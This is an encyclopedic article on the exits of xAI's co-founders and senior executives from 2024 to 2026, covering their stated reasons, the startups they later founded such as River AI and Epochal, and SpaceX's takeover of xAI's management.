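# Departures of xAI's co-founders and executives, 2024 to 2026

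## The founding team and the first three co-founders to leave

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company, the maker of Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Elon Musk, who also heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, started it in 2023 with eleven co-founders, most of them researchers or engineers from established AI laboratories. SpaceX has owned it since February 2026. By the end of the following month every one of the eleven had left. Kyle Kosic went in mid-2024, Christian Szegedy in February 2025 and Igor Babuschkin in August 2025; the other eight all left in the first three months of 2026.

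### The company and its names

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023 with Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, and announced it on 12 July. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) describes his odd position at the time. He had helped to create OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but had left its board in 2018 and criticised it ever since. In the same month that he incorporated a competitor, he joined a public call for developers to pause the training of powerful AI. The mission stated on xAI's website was to "understand the true nature of the universe", and the site listed as an adviser Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of existential dangers from developing AI quickly. xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose alongside profit,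 but had dropped that status by May 2024.

xAI's ownership changed twice. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X Corp., the Musk company that runs the social network X (formerly Twitter), in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Both companies came under a new parent company, X.AI Holdings. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in another all-stock deal, which valued xAI at $250 billion. In May Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, in the largest initial public offering to date.

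xAI also changed its name twice after all its co-founders had left. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026. In October, after President Trump had told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, an X user asked Musk whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI, and Musk agreed. Within the month, the company's website and legal terms used the name SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### The eleven co-founders

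Reports disagree on whether xAI had eleven co-founders or twelve because some count Musk and others don't. On launch day the website listed a team that Metz and McBride counted as "12 men, including Musk". Later reports often repeated the number without mentioning that it included him. Fortune (2026) wrote in February 2026 that six of the original 12 members had left, cutting the founding team in half, and The Decoder (2026) wrote of "twelve original co-founders". Without Musk, six departures were slightly more than half the team, and five people remained. The Next Web (2026) used eleven when it reported the last exits in March.

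*xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023) is the fullest early record of where the co-founders came from. Beltran compiled it four months after the launch, largely from LinkedIn profiles. It covers ten of the eleven co-founders, leaving out Jimmy Ba, whose background Metz and McBride describe. It also includes two early employees who were not co-founders, Fabio Aguilera-Convers from Tesla and Xiao Sun from Meta.

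| Co-founder | Before xAI | Role at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto, assistant professor | Researcher |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind; OpenAI for nearly two years | Chief engineer |
| Zihang Dai | Google, research scientist, more than three years | Technical staff |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI, technical staff | Oversaw infrastructure |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google and DeepMind | Led the pretraining team |
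| Ross Nordeen | Tesla, technical program manager, nearly four years | Technical staff; Musk's "right-hand operator" |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind, staff research engineer, more than six years | Founding member |
| Christian Szegedy | Google, staff research scientist, nearly 13 years in all | AI researcher |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google, research scientist; Stanford | Led the reasoning team |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research, five years | Mathematician |
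| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind, research scientist; doctorate from Toronto | Technical staff; later head of the Imagine team |

Some roles in the last column are vague because several founders called themselves simply "member of technical staff" in xAI's early days. The more specific roles come mostly from press reports written when people left. Those for Kosic and Wu are from Fortune, and those for Babuschkin, Kroiss and Nordeen are from The Next Web, with a phrase from Business Insider in Nordeen's. Pretraining, which Kroiss led, is the first and largest stage of training a language model and uses a very large body of text.

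Seven of the eleven had worked for Google or for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Ba had been a DeepMind intern. Two came from OpenAI. Only Nordeen came from another of Musk's companies. Ba was probably the best known of them outside the industry. He and Diederik Kingma wrote the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's internal numbers during training. According to Metz and McBride, the paper was the most cited in artificial intelligence, with 95,460 citations by July 2023. Ba had studied under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and was on leave from the university when he joined.

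Some reputable reports misspell names. Metz and McBride spell Dai's first name "Zizhang", and The Decoder spells Kosic as "Kosier". Zhang appears in one place as a Toronto academic and in another as a former DeepMind research scientist. These descriptions are consistent, because he took his doctorate at Toronto and worked at DeepMind.

### Kyle Kosic and Christian Szegedy

Kosic was the first to leave. He had been a software engineer at OnScale and a quantitative analyst at Lucena Research before he joined OpenAI in 2021. He moved to xAI in May 2023, two months before Musk announced it, and oversaw its infrastructure, the computing systems used to train and run its models. In June 2024, he returned to OpenAI as a member of its technical staff.

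Kosic, the co-founder in charge of infrastructure, left in June 2024, the same month the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI would build Colossus, the Memphis data-center cluster that would train later versions of Grok. Colossus was the company's largest infrastructure project, and it went into full operation that December. Fortune reported that Kosic had moved to OpenAI but gave no reason, and nothing other than the timing connects his departure to the project.

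Fortune's February 2026 tally also wrongly lists Kosic among five exits "within the past year", though he left in mid-2024. The five were Szegedy, Babuschkin, Yang, Wu and Ba, and Kosic's earlier exit brought the total to six. This small error makes the early departures look closer together than they were. Eight months passed between Kosic's exit and Szegedy's, and six more before Babuschkin's.

Kosic left OpenAI in 2026 to join Project Prometheus, a startup that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos set up in 2025 to apply AI to the physical world, including industry. He had also changed laboratories in 2023 and 2024, so his return from xAI to OpenAI is weak evidence about either laboratory.

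Szegedy's exit is harder to interpret, since too little is on record to call it either a protest or a friendly parting. He had spent nearly 13 years at Google, longer than any other co-founder is known to have spent with a single previous employer, but stayed less than two at xAI. He left in February 2025, the month xAI released Grok 3 and the month before it bought X. He reportedly went on to Morph, an AI startup, and then to Math Inc., which works on AI for mathematics. If so, he moved from a general-purpose laboratory to narrower research, though that doesn't establish why he left. Fortune and The Decoder identify him by his former employer in their lists of exits and give no reason for his departure.

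### Igor Babuschkin

Babuschkin's departure is better documented because he explained it in public. He was the company's chief engineer, and on 13 August 2025 he announced on X that it was his last day. SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025) reports that in the post he recalled first meeting Musk, when they talked for hours about AI and agreed that the world needed "a new AI company with a different kind of mission". He wrote that Musk had warned for years of the dangers of powerful AI and that they shared a vision of AI that would benefit humanity, so they recruited like-minded engineers and started work.

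Babuschkin's stated reason for leaving grew out of the same concern. He described a dinner with Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. They discussed how to build AI systems safely, so that the children who grow up with them can flourish. Babuschkin linked his decision to leave to that conversation. He would start an investment firm, Babuschkin Ventures, to support AI safety research and back startups whose AI and agentic systems (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) "advance humanity and unlock the mysteries of our universe". The last phrase is close to xAI's mission statement. He closed with "The singularity is near, but humanity’s future is bright!" The singularity here means the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow.

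Musk replied with thanks. "We wouldn’t be here without you," he wrote.

So both sides presented the parting as amicable. SiliconANGLE set it against a bad few months for Grok, which in May 2025 had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted and in July had produced Nazi rhetoric, but it also noted that Babuschkin had only good things to say about the company. His post gives a reason to go somewhere else and no complaint about the place he was leaving. Whether worry about xAI's own conduct played a part is a separate matter, which a farewell post of this kind could hardly settle: a departing co-founder has obvious reasons to be polite. (SiliconANGLE also has him growing up in the United States, a detail for which the post offers no support.)

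It is unclear what Babuschkin Ventures has done since. Babuschkin went on to found his own company, and was raising money for it within a year of announcing that he would invest in other people's startups. The fund is not among the company's named investors, and the company's account of his career mentions DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI but not the fund.

### River AI

That startup is River AI, based in Palo Alto. Accounts differ on when it began, mostly because they date different events. Let's Data Science's *Igor Babuschkin Seeks Up to $1B for River AI*, a summary of reporting by Forbes, gives 20 April 2026 as the date of its incorporation in Nevada, based on company documents. The company became public knowledge in mid-May, when Forbes published *xAI Cofounder Igor Babuschkin In Talks To Raise Up To $1 Billion* (2026). Some accounts give a launch date of June, but Forbes had already named the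 company and its founder by then.

According to Forbes' unnamed sources, Babuschkin wanted to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $5 billion and was putting in up to $100 million of his own money. The sources said the venture capital firm General Catalyst was in talks to lead the round. Forbes said the size of the deal could still change.

On 11 August 2026 River AI announced $1.1 billion in funding, slightly more than the earlier figure. General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the investment. The other investors included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture arm of the chipmaker AMD, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company. Axios (2026) reported the same sum and the same investors. Fenwick, the law firm that acted for River AI, describes the money as "Seed and Series A funding", meaning a startup's first outside investment and the round that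 normally follows it. The $1.1 billion therefore covers two stages, and the split between them is not public.

Two figures from the May talks remain unconfirmed. Stanciuc (2026), in *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own*, notes that River AI disclosed no valuation, so the $5 billion is a reported target rather than a confirmed price. The announcement also omits how much of his own money Babuschkin put in.

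River AI describes its long-term aim as personal AI, systems that keep learning about the individual who uses them. For now, it sells a service to businesses. A customer chooses an open-weight model, whose trained internal numbers (weights) anyone can download, and pays River AI to train it further for a particular job. One technique on offer is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves a layer's large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer multiplies its input by W + BA instead of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

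The other technique is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, is scored on each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This is harder to run because one copy of the model usually produces the attempts while another learns from them, and the operator has to pass updated weights quickly between the two and keep their behaviour consistent. River AI takes over that work. It advertises a complex training run in 15 to 20 minutes and "two to four times the cost savings" of closed alternatives, presumably meaning a quarter to half the price. Stanciuc notes that nobody outside the company has tested these claims. River AI is also designing hardware that would let a personal model run close to its user.

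River AI fits only loosely with the reason Babuschkin gave for leaving xAI. The announcement never mentions safety. It does mention alignment, which usually means making an AI system act as people intend, but it uses the word to mean fitting a model to each user instead of "aligning one model to billions of users". Babuschkin may well believe that spreading control over AI is a way to make it safe, and his argument that AI should work for the person using it, "not the lab that trained it", suggests so. Plenty of safety researchers would disagree, because anyone who can download and retrain a model can also train away its safeguards. River AI is also a commercial AI developer with chipmakers among its backers, which makes it much closer to the business he left than to the safety fund he announced.

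River AI may also have hired staff from xAI. According to the announcement, its founding team has experience from xAI and Tesla, but Babuschkin is the only member named, and the xAI experience could be his alone.

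## How the other eight co-founders left between January and March 2026

Three co-founders left xAI before 2026, the last of them Babuschkin in August 2025. The other eight left within ten weeks, beginning five months after his exit. One left in January, 13 days before the SpaceX merger of 2 February 2026, and seven left in the 53 days after it. xAI lost a co-founder about every five months in the 20 months or so between Kosic's exit and the merger, compared with one every seven or eight days afterward.

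| Co-founder | Exit in 2026 | Last known post at xAI | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Yang | 20 January | Mathematician | Lyme disease |
| Tony Wu | 9 February | Head of reasoning | None |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February | Head of research and safety | A wish to rethink "the big picture" |
| Toby Pohlen | Late February | Head of Macrohard | None known |
| Zihang Dai | Week of 9 March | Technical staff | None known |
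| Guodong Zhang | 12 March | Head of Imagine, the image and video product | None known |
| Manuel Kroiss | Late March | Coding models and machine-learning infrastructure | None known |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March | Operations | None known |

Yang, Wu, Ba and Zhang announced their own exits. This is good evidence that they resigned, though companies often let people they have pushed out announce their own departures. The other four exits are unexplained.

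### Greg Yang

Yang stepped down because he had Lyme disease. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) quotes his post on X, in which he guessed that he had caught it long before. He wrote that the symptoms weren't noticeable "until I pushed myself hard building xAI and weakened my immune system". He planned to advise the company informally while he recovered.

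There is no obvious reason to doubt this. Yang connected his illness with how hard he had worked at xAI, though not as a complaint, and his is the only stated reason among the eight that touches on working conditions. It has no connection with the merger or with any quarrel over Grok, so it is little help in explaining why the others left.

### Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba

Wu posted his resignation late on Monday 9 February. Some reports date it to the 10th, probably because it was already Tuesday in time zones further east. He ran the teams working on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering, and according to The Decoder he reported directly to Musk. He had worked on the subject for years. LatestLY's *Yuhuai 'Tony' Wu, Co-Founder of xAI, Resigns and Thanks Elon Musk* (2026) credits him with work on STaR, Minerva and AlphaGeometry. STaR is a method in which a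 model writes out its reasoning on many problems and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. Minerva was a Google language model for mathematics and science, and AlphaGeometry is a DeepMind system that solves geometry problems from mathematical olympiads.

In his farewell, Wu thanked Musk, recalled "all those battles we have fought together" and called his time at xAI the "ride of a lifetime". He wrote that it was time for his "next chapter" but did not say what it would be.

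Ba followed on Tuesday. He had led research and safety, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), and promised to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team". In his post, he described xAI's mission as pushing humanity up the "Kardashev tech tree", a reference to a scale that ranks civilisations by how much energy they command. This differs from xAI's 2023 mission of understanding the universe and is closer to the interests of SpaceX, which had bought xAI a week earlier. He also predicted that recursive self-improvement loops, in which AI systems improve themselves, would "likely go live" within twelve months.

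Ba said he was leaving because he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a joke from his own field. In training, the gradient shows which way to adjust each of a neural network's internal numbers, and Ba's best-known paper describes a way of using it. The phrase is too vague to explain much, and the Reuters report *xAI Co-Founders Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba Join Exodus* (Bueno Rebolledo and Thomas, 2026) treated both Wu and Ba as having given no reason.

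According to Bueno Rebolledo and Thomas, the Financial Times reported that Ba resigned after tensions within the technical team over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models, at a time when Musk was pressing to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. They do not describe the newspaper's sources, and Ba did not immediately respond when they asked him about the account through X. They do not say that the tensions caused Ba's resignation, and the account they relay concerns Ba, not Wu.

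Theo Wayt of The Information partly supports the Financial Times account of pressure over the models. He had written the week before about Musk's dissatisfaction with Grok's progress. He also went further than the Financial Times, writing that when Musk concentrates on a problem, people leave either because he fires them or because he makes them miserable enough to quit, and that this "seems to have been the case again". This is the closest the February coverage cited here comes to reporting a removal, but Wayt was inferring from Musk's habits and did not say which had happened to Wu or Ba. He expected other senior people to leave within weeks, and they did.

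Firstpost's later *Elon Musk’s xAI loses final co-founders amid exits* (2026) reports that Wu and Ba resigned "citing internal developments at the company". Reuters found no such explanation in either man's post, and the surviving quotations support Reuters. Journalists reported the tension over performance, but neither man has given it as his reason for leaving.

Another possible cause was the scandal over Grok, which for weeks that winter had let people make sexualised deepfakes of real people. xAI backed down only under pressure from authorities. The Decoder wrote that Wu's exit was probably unrelated because his tone towards Musk was friendly, but that is weak evidence either way. The scandal was closer to Ba's work, since he led safety, but his post did not mention it.

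Neither man appears to have announced a new job or company by early December 2026.

### Toby Pohlen and the pause of Macrohard

On 11 February, the day after Ba left, Musk divided xAI into four teams, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported. Pohlen took charge of Macrohard, the team building AI agents that do the work of a software company, but he had left by the end of the month.

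By mid-March, xAI had reportedly paused the project. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, blames the stall on the loss of talent and calls Macrohard xAI's biggest bet in AI, an agent able to do anything a white-collar worker can. The pause came to light about two weeks after Pohlen left. Losing its leader within weeks may have stopped the project, but Pohlen could equally have left because the project was going badly or because xAI was about to shelve it. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives no reason for his exit and no next employer.

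The same article reports two co-founder exits in February, but three co-founders, Wu, Ba and Pohlen, left that month. Its total of nine departures by 16 March is correct.

### Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang

Dai and Zhang left in the same week of March. Dai is the least documented of the eight. His title at xAI was only ever member of technical staff, and his reputation rests on earlier work. The most detailed account of that work is *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026), by 量子位, a Chinese technology outlet known in English as QbitAI. In 2019 Dai worked on two language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, with Yang Zhilin, who later founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI. Earlier models could take in only a fixed length of text at once. Transformer-XL got past this limit by carrying over what it had computed for one stretch of text into the next. XLNet for a time beat BERT, then Google's standard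 language model, on a range of tasks.

Zhang announced his departure on Thursday 12 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Musk wrote the same day that xAI "was not built right". Zhang had been one of the central people on Grok. He had led work on pretraining, reported directly to Musk and run Grok Code, the company's programming tool. In the February reorganisation he moved to Imagine, while Kroiss took over coding models and machine learning infrastructure.

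About a month before he left, Zhang changed jobs and gave up a product that Musk publicly called uncompetitive in the week of Zhang's exit. Zhang may have been demoted and then left, or he may have been moved in an ordinary reshuffle and then decided to start a company, which he went on to do.

Executives from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies, were reportedly reviewing xAI around this time to assess its teams and streamline the organisation. Firstpost mentions the review in one sentence at the end of March, without naming a source or saying when it began. If the report is right, the review may have led to some of the co-founders' exits, but Firstpost does not establish this or connect the review with Dai or Zhang.

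### Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen

Less than two weeks after Zhang and Dai left, news broke that Kroiss was also leaving. The Next Web reported that he had told people of his plans in March, which suggests that he chose to leave rather than being suddenly dismissed. It identified him as the leader of the pretraining team, while 量子位 reported that he was in charge of coding models and infrastructure from February. These accounts can both be right if he was known for leading pretraining but held the other job at the end. Before xAI, he worked at DeepMind on AlphaStar, a system that reached the top "grandmaster" league of the strategy game StarCraft II.

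Nordeen was the last to leave, on Friday 27 March. He came from Tesla, and Firstpost reports that he had taken part in the major organisational changes after Musk bought Twitter. He was not a researcher and had the longest history in Musk's companies of any co-founder, so a dispute over research or model quality is a less plausible explanation for his exit than for Ba's. Neither The Next Web nor Firstpost gives a reason for his departure or says where he went next.

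### Epochal

Zhang, Dai and Kroiss, three of the last four co-founders to leave, launched Epochal on 24 November 2026 to build AI that can forecast events. Zhang is chief executive. They have taken more of xAI's staff with them than Babuschkin is known to have taken. The core team includes Frank Luan, who ran xAI's data-scaling team, and Alex Bocharoff, a machine-learning engineer from xAI and the internet company Cloudflare, as well as people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

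Epochal's founders argue that the best measure of intelligence is the ability to predict the future, because prediction takes a deep understanding of the real world. They also say that every decision is a prediction, so superhuman forecasting would reshape almost every industry. They plan to build a frontier model, one at the leading edge of what AI can do, to help people make decisions. They argue that they can train it because predictions can be checked against what happens. Models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for most questions about the world. Epochal calls checking predictions against later events "time as the universal verifier", and it wants to avoid the wait by using events that have already happened.

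An AI agent with internet access can look up what happened instead of forecasting it. Epochal's first product, Time Portal, is meant to prevent this. It gives the agent a version of the web as it stood at a chosen moment, drawn from more than a trillion archived pages, and the agent makes its forecast from what it finds there. A screenshot in Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (2026) shows the date set to 31 December 1995 and a question about whether a computer can beat a chess champion. Six weeks after that date, IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov.

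Time Portal has three parts: a search engine that returns only old material, a tool that opens pages as they were on a chosen date, and a sandbox, an isolated computer on which the agent can run programs. Even small leaks of later information matter in all three. The Wayback Machine, the best-known public archive of the web, returns the saved copy closest to the date requested, even if that copy is slightly later. Time Portal rejects a copy made even 72 seconds too late, because a page saved just after an election call or a lottery draw would give away the answer. It then uses an earlier copy or reports that the page does not exist. In the sandbox, the clock, the operating system and the software available for download all match the chosen date, so an agent that checks the time does not discover that the date is simulated.

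An archive of this size also contains many near-copies, such as one news story under many headlines. Epochal merges them with MinHash, a standard technique. It treats each page as a set of short runs of words and defines the similarity of pages A and B as the number of runs they share divided by the number found in either, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Computing this for every pair among a trillion pages would take far too long, so MinHash turns each run into a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest for each page. The probability that two pages have the same smallest number equals their similarity. Repeating the step with different random functions gives every page a short fingerprint, and near-copies have fingerprints that mostly match.

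To test whether the imitation of the past was good enough, Epochal had agents with live internet access forecast 347 open questions from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, and recorded the error on each. Some weeks later, when the answers were known, it reran the same questions in three ways.

| Second run | Correlation with the original errors |
|---|---|
| Time Portal, set to the time of the first forecast | 0.98 |
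| Today's internet | 0.16 |
| No internet | 0.49 |

The agents made almost no errors with today's internet, because they could find the answers. With no internet, they did worse than they had originally. Through Time Portal, they got the same things wrong as before, by about the same amount, as expected from a faithful copy of the past.

This is strong evidence that the portal can recreate the web of a few weeks ago. Recreating the more distant past is harder because Time Portal controls what an agent can look up, but not what its underlying model has already learned. The training data of a model built in 2026 includes who won at chess in 1997, whatever date the sandbox is set to. This hardly mattered in the test because the events were too recent to be in the model's training data. It would matter a great deal for most of the archive's 30 years, unless Epochal trained a model only on text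 written before the date in question. The test also doesn't show whether practice in the portal makes a model better at forecasting, which is the company's purpose. 量子位 treats that improvement as a result Epochal has yet to deliver.

Bloomberg reported that Zhang was backing Epochal with $100 million of his own money, the same amount Babuschkin was reportedly ready to put into River AI. Reports differ on whether Zhang has already invested it. Constantin (2026), in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*, and Le Monde Informatique both say he has. *xAI三名元老创办Epochal押注AI预测* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, says he will invest it. So does Балакирев's Russian summary of the Bloomberg story, *Выходцы из xAI Маска создают стартап для прогнозирования будущего с помощью ИИ* (2026). Both cite one or more people familiar with the matter. Epochal has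 named no other investor. The $100 million is not much for a company that plans a frontier model, and River AI raised eleven times as much.

Constantin points out that Epochal has also not said how it assembled the archive or whether it has licences for the pages. Its own crawler can fetch more than ten billion web pages a day, but only as they are now, so copies of pages from the 1990s that have since changed or vanished must have come from somebody else's archive.

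## Finance, legal and operating executives who left, and who replaced them

xAI lost much of its business leadership in the summer of 2025, before most of its co-founders left in early 2026. The chief executive of X, xAI's finance chief and its general counsel all left between July and early August, shortly before Babuschkin. Musk filled the finance and legal posts with people who had worked with him elsewhere. After the SpaceX merger, he relied mainly on SpaceX managers.

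### Finance

Mike Liberatore became xAI's chief financial officer in April 2025, after almost nine years at the home-rental company Airbnb. According to Fortune (2025), he helped xAI raise $10 billion and expand its data centers before leaving in late July. Reports differ on whether he stayed three or four months. In a LinkedIn post quoted by the Financial Times (2025), he described his time there as "102 days – 7 days per week in the office; 120+ hours per week". He added that he loved working hard, and the quoted parts of the post don't include a reason for leaving.

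Saeedy and Jin (2025), in *Executives at xAI clashed with Musk advisers before departing*, reported that several executives left after clashes with Jared Birchall and John Hering, two of Musk's closest advisers. Birchall and Hering oversaw daily operations while Musk made the final decisions, and some executives felt that xAI had no formal chain of command. Some said they left because they thought some of the financial projections were unrealistic. Birchall also ran Musk's family office, Excession, and these executives questioned its role in managing some of xAI's cash and accounting.

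Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, called any suggestion of improper financials "false and defamatory" and said that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers audited them. This answers only part of the complaint, because an audit covers a company's past accounts and not its forecasts. A person close to xAI told Saeedy and Jin that the company had full confidence in its forecasts.

Gizmodo's *What's Driving the Turnover at Musk's AI Startup?* notes that the Wall Street Journal report by Saeedy and Jin doesn't name the executives who clashed with the advisers. But sources told the Financial Times that Liberatore was among those who fell out with some of Musk's inner circle over corporate structure and tough financial targets. The account is plausible, because a finance chief would have had good reason to object if a family office was handling part of the company's cash. However, the sources are unnamed,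 and the newspaper doesn't say that the dispute caused his exit.

Liberatore joined OpenAI on 16 September 2025 as business finance officer for AI infrastructure, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the trade publication CFO Dive. He supports the team that secures OpenAI's computing power, which is similar to his data-center work at xAI. He reports to Sarah Friar, who held OpenAI's top finance job, although CFO Dive later described his role as the top one.

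xAI then went more than two months without a publicly known finance chief. In October, Musk gave the job to Anthony Armstrong, who had advised him on the purchase of Twitter as a banker at Morgan Stanley. Armstrong had also been a senior adviser at the federal government's personnel office while Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. He took charge of finance at both xAI and X, where he replaced Mahmoud Reza Banki.

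Armstrong left after six months. Reuters' *CFO Anthony Armstrong leaves xAI, the Information reports* (2026) reported his exit on 9 April 2026. The merger had already reduced his job, and he answered to Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, who held the same post for the combined company. Armstrong has not publicly said why he left. Shawn Cole, a recruiter, told CFO Dive that Armstrong "may have always been more of a transitional hire", useful for raising money and making deals but less so for preparing a company to go public. Cole was an outside observer and did not claim to know what happened, but his explanation fits the timing because SpaceX had submitted draft papers for a stock-market listing the week before.

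xAI did not tell CFO Dive whether it had appointed a successor, and none is publicly known. Finance has remained under Johnsen, who has been SpaceX's only finance chief since 2011, according to Lazarus (2026), in *Meet the SpaceX insiders Elon Musk trusts to run his $1.25 trillion*. xAI's previous two finance chiefs served less than ten months between them.

### Legal

Robert Keele joined xAI as its top lawyer in May 2024 and left in early August 2025, within a week of Liberatore's departure. His tenure was about 15 months by those dates, though the Financial Times put it at 16. He announced his exit with an AI-generated video of a lawyer in a suit screaming while shovelling molten coal.

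The two reasons that reports usually give come from his post. "I love my two toddlers and I don't get to see them enough," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Names Former Rocket Scientist New Legal Affairs Head* (2025). He called the job a dream and the team incredible. He also wrote that "there's daylight between our worldviews", meaning his own and Musk's, then praised Musk's vision, commitment and intelligence in the same sentence.

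*xAI Legal Head Robert Keele Resigns* (Aimuengheuwa, 2025) presents family and an ideological difference with Musk as the two main reasons Keele left. Keele's post clearly gives family as a reason. Treating the ideological difference as a main reason is an interpretation, because Keele mentioned it only in passing, as something that had not stopped him admiring Musk, and didn't say what it was about. He may have meant more by it. The Financial Times found that few people who leave Musk's companies criticise him, for fear of retribution, so even a mild remark is unusual. Keele is now general counsel of Skydio, an American drone maker and defense contractor.

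Lily Lim took over from Keele. She had joined xAI in late 2024 to work on product and privacy law, and had earlier been a spacecraft navigation engineer at NASA, where she worked on the Magellan mission to Venus. She left a few months after replacing Keele. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s Boring Company, xAI Get In-House Legal Overhaul* (2025) reports that she praised Musk and her colleagues on X, and wrote that she had worked more than 100 hours a week. Like Liberatore, she didn't give her hours as the reason she left. Keele came closest to giving that reason when he wrote about his children.

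At least half a dozen other lawyers left within a few months in late 2025, while xAI was preparing to move its legal staff into X's larger department. Some may have left because of that consolidation, but Bloomberg Law doesn't report how many resigned. One of the lawyers who left, former head of commercial legal work Raghu Rao, joined Oracle's cloud business on 1 December.

James Burnham, DOGE's general counsel until June 2025, became general counsel of xAI that November (Bravender, 2025, *Ex-DOGE attorney joins Musk AI firm*). He was the third person to lead the legal team since the summer. Like Armstrong, he served both xAI and X and came from Musk's circle in government, but he stayed longer. He was still in the job in late May 2026, when he told staff to limit their contact with employees of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX was considering buying (Bloomberg, 2026, *Musk’s xAI Warns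 Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees*). SpaceX could not take over the top legal job as easily as it had taken over finance, because its own longtime general counsel had retired before the listing and Lazarus found no named successor.

### X, product and infrastructure

Musk hired Linda Yaccarino as chief executive of X in May 2023. She left in July 2025, which counts as an xAI departure because xAI had bought X that March.

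In her farewell, Yaccarino thanked Musk for trusting her with "the responsibility of protecting free speech" and with turning the company around. She gave no reason for leaving. The Financial Times reported that she had become frustrated that Musk made decisions alone and criticized X's advertising revenue. She left the same month that Grok praised Hitler on X, but only the timing connects the two events. She became chief executive of eMed, a digital health company, the following month. Musk had not replaced her at X by February 2026, according to Fortune.

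X also lost several senior engineers and product managers who reported directly to Musk and were helping to combine it with xAI. They included Haofei Wang, the head of product engineering, and Patrick Traughber, who ran consumer products and payments. Both had left by the end of September 2025. Two communications executives returned to their former employers, Dave Heinzinger after three months at X and John Stoll after nine. These departures probably made the integration harder, though the Financial Times doesn't report any project that failed as a result.

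OpenAI hired Uday Ruddarraju, who had overseen infrastructure engineering for both X and xAI, and Michael Dalton, an infrastructure engineer. Kosic, the co-founder who had overseen infrastructure at xAI, had already returned to OpenAI in 2024. Including Liberatore, four people who had worked on xAI's computing or its financing moved to OpenAI.

xAI treated the loss of engineers to OpenAI as more than ordinary competition. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching engineers in order to obtain xAI's code and data-center secrets. OpenAI called the suit "the latest chapter in Musk's ongoing harassment". The Financial Times doesn't say whether the accusation covered Ruddarraju or Dalton.

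### SpaceX managers take over

Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president and chief operating officer, has formally helped oversee xAI's operations since the merger in February 2026. Michael Nicolls, the senior vice president in charge of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became xAI's president in April, within days of the news that Armstrong had left. In a memo described in Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, Nicolls told staff that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors and announced another overhaul of its engineering team, which no longer included any of the co-founders.

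Nicolls's appointment also addressed a complaint from 2025, when executives objected that two advisers were running xAI for Musk without a formal chain of command. Now one manager had a title and clear responsibility. By early May, Wayt (2026), in *SpaceX and xAI*, described Nicolls as in charge of the company. He was still president in early December. Musk still made the final decisions, so the change was probably smaller than the new title suggests.

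A second Starlink employee, Jack Garabedian, took over xAI's human data team in June. The team includes hundreds of specialists who help train Grok on subjects from finance to science. Garabedian is an engineer who had been with SpaceX since 2021. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that he replaced Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer who had worked at xAI for a year and a half.

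Over the summer, Musk then turned to the data centers, replacing several leaders of the team building them with executives from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*. According to Drecksler's 3 September summary of that report, *SpaceX replaces AI data center leaders with rocket executives after reliability problems* (2026), Jake Palmer, who ran physical infrastructure, left in late July. Wesley Salandro, formerly vice president of production for the Falcon rockets and the Dragon spacecraft, and Logan McConnell, from SpaceX's Starbase launch site in Texas, joined the infrastructure team.

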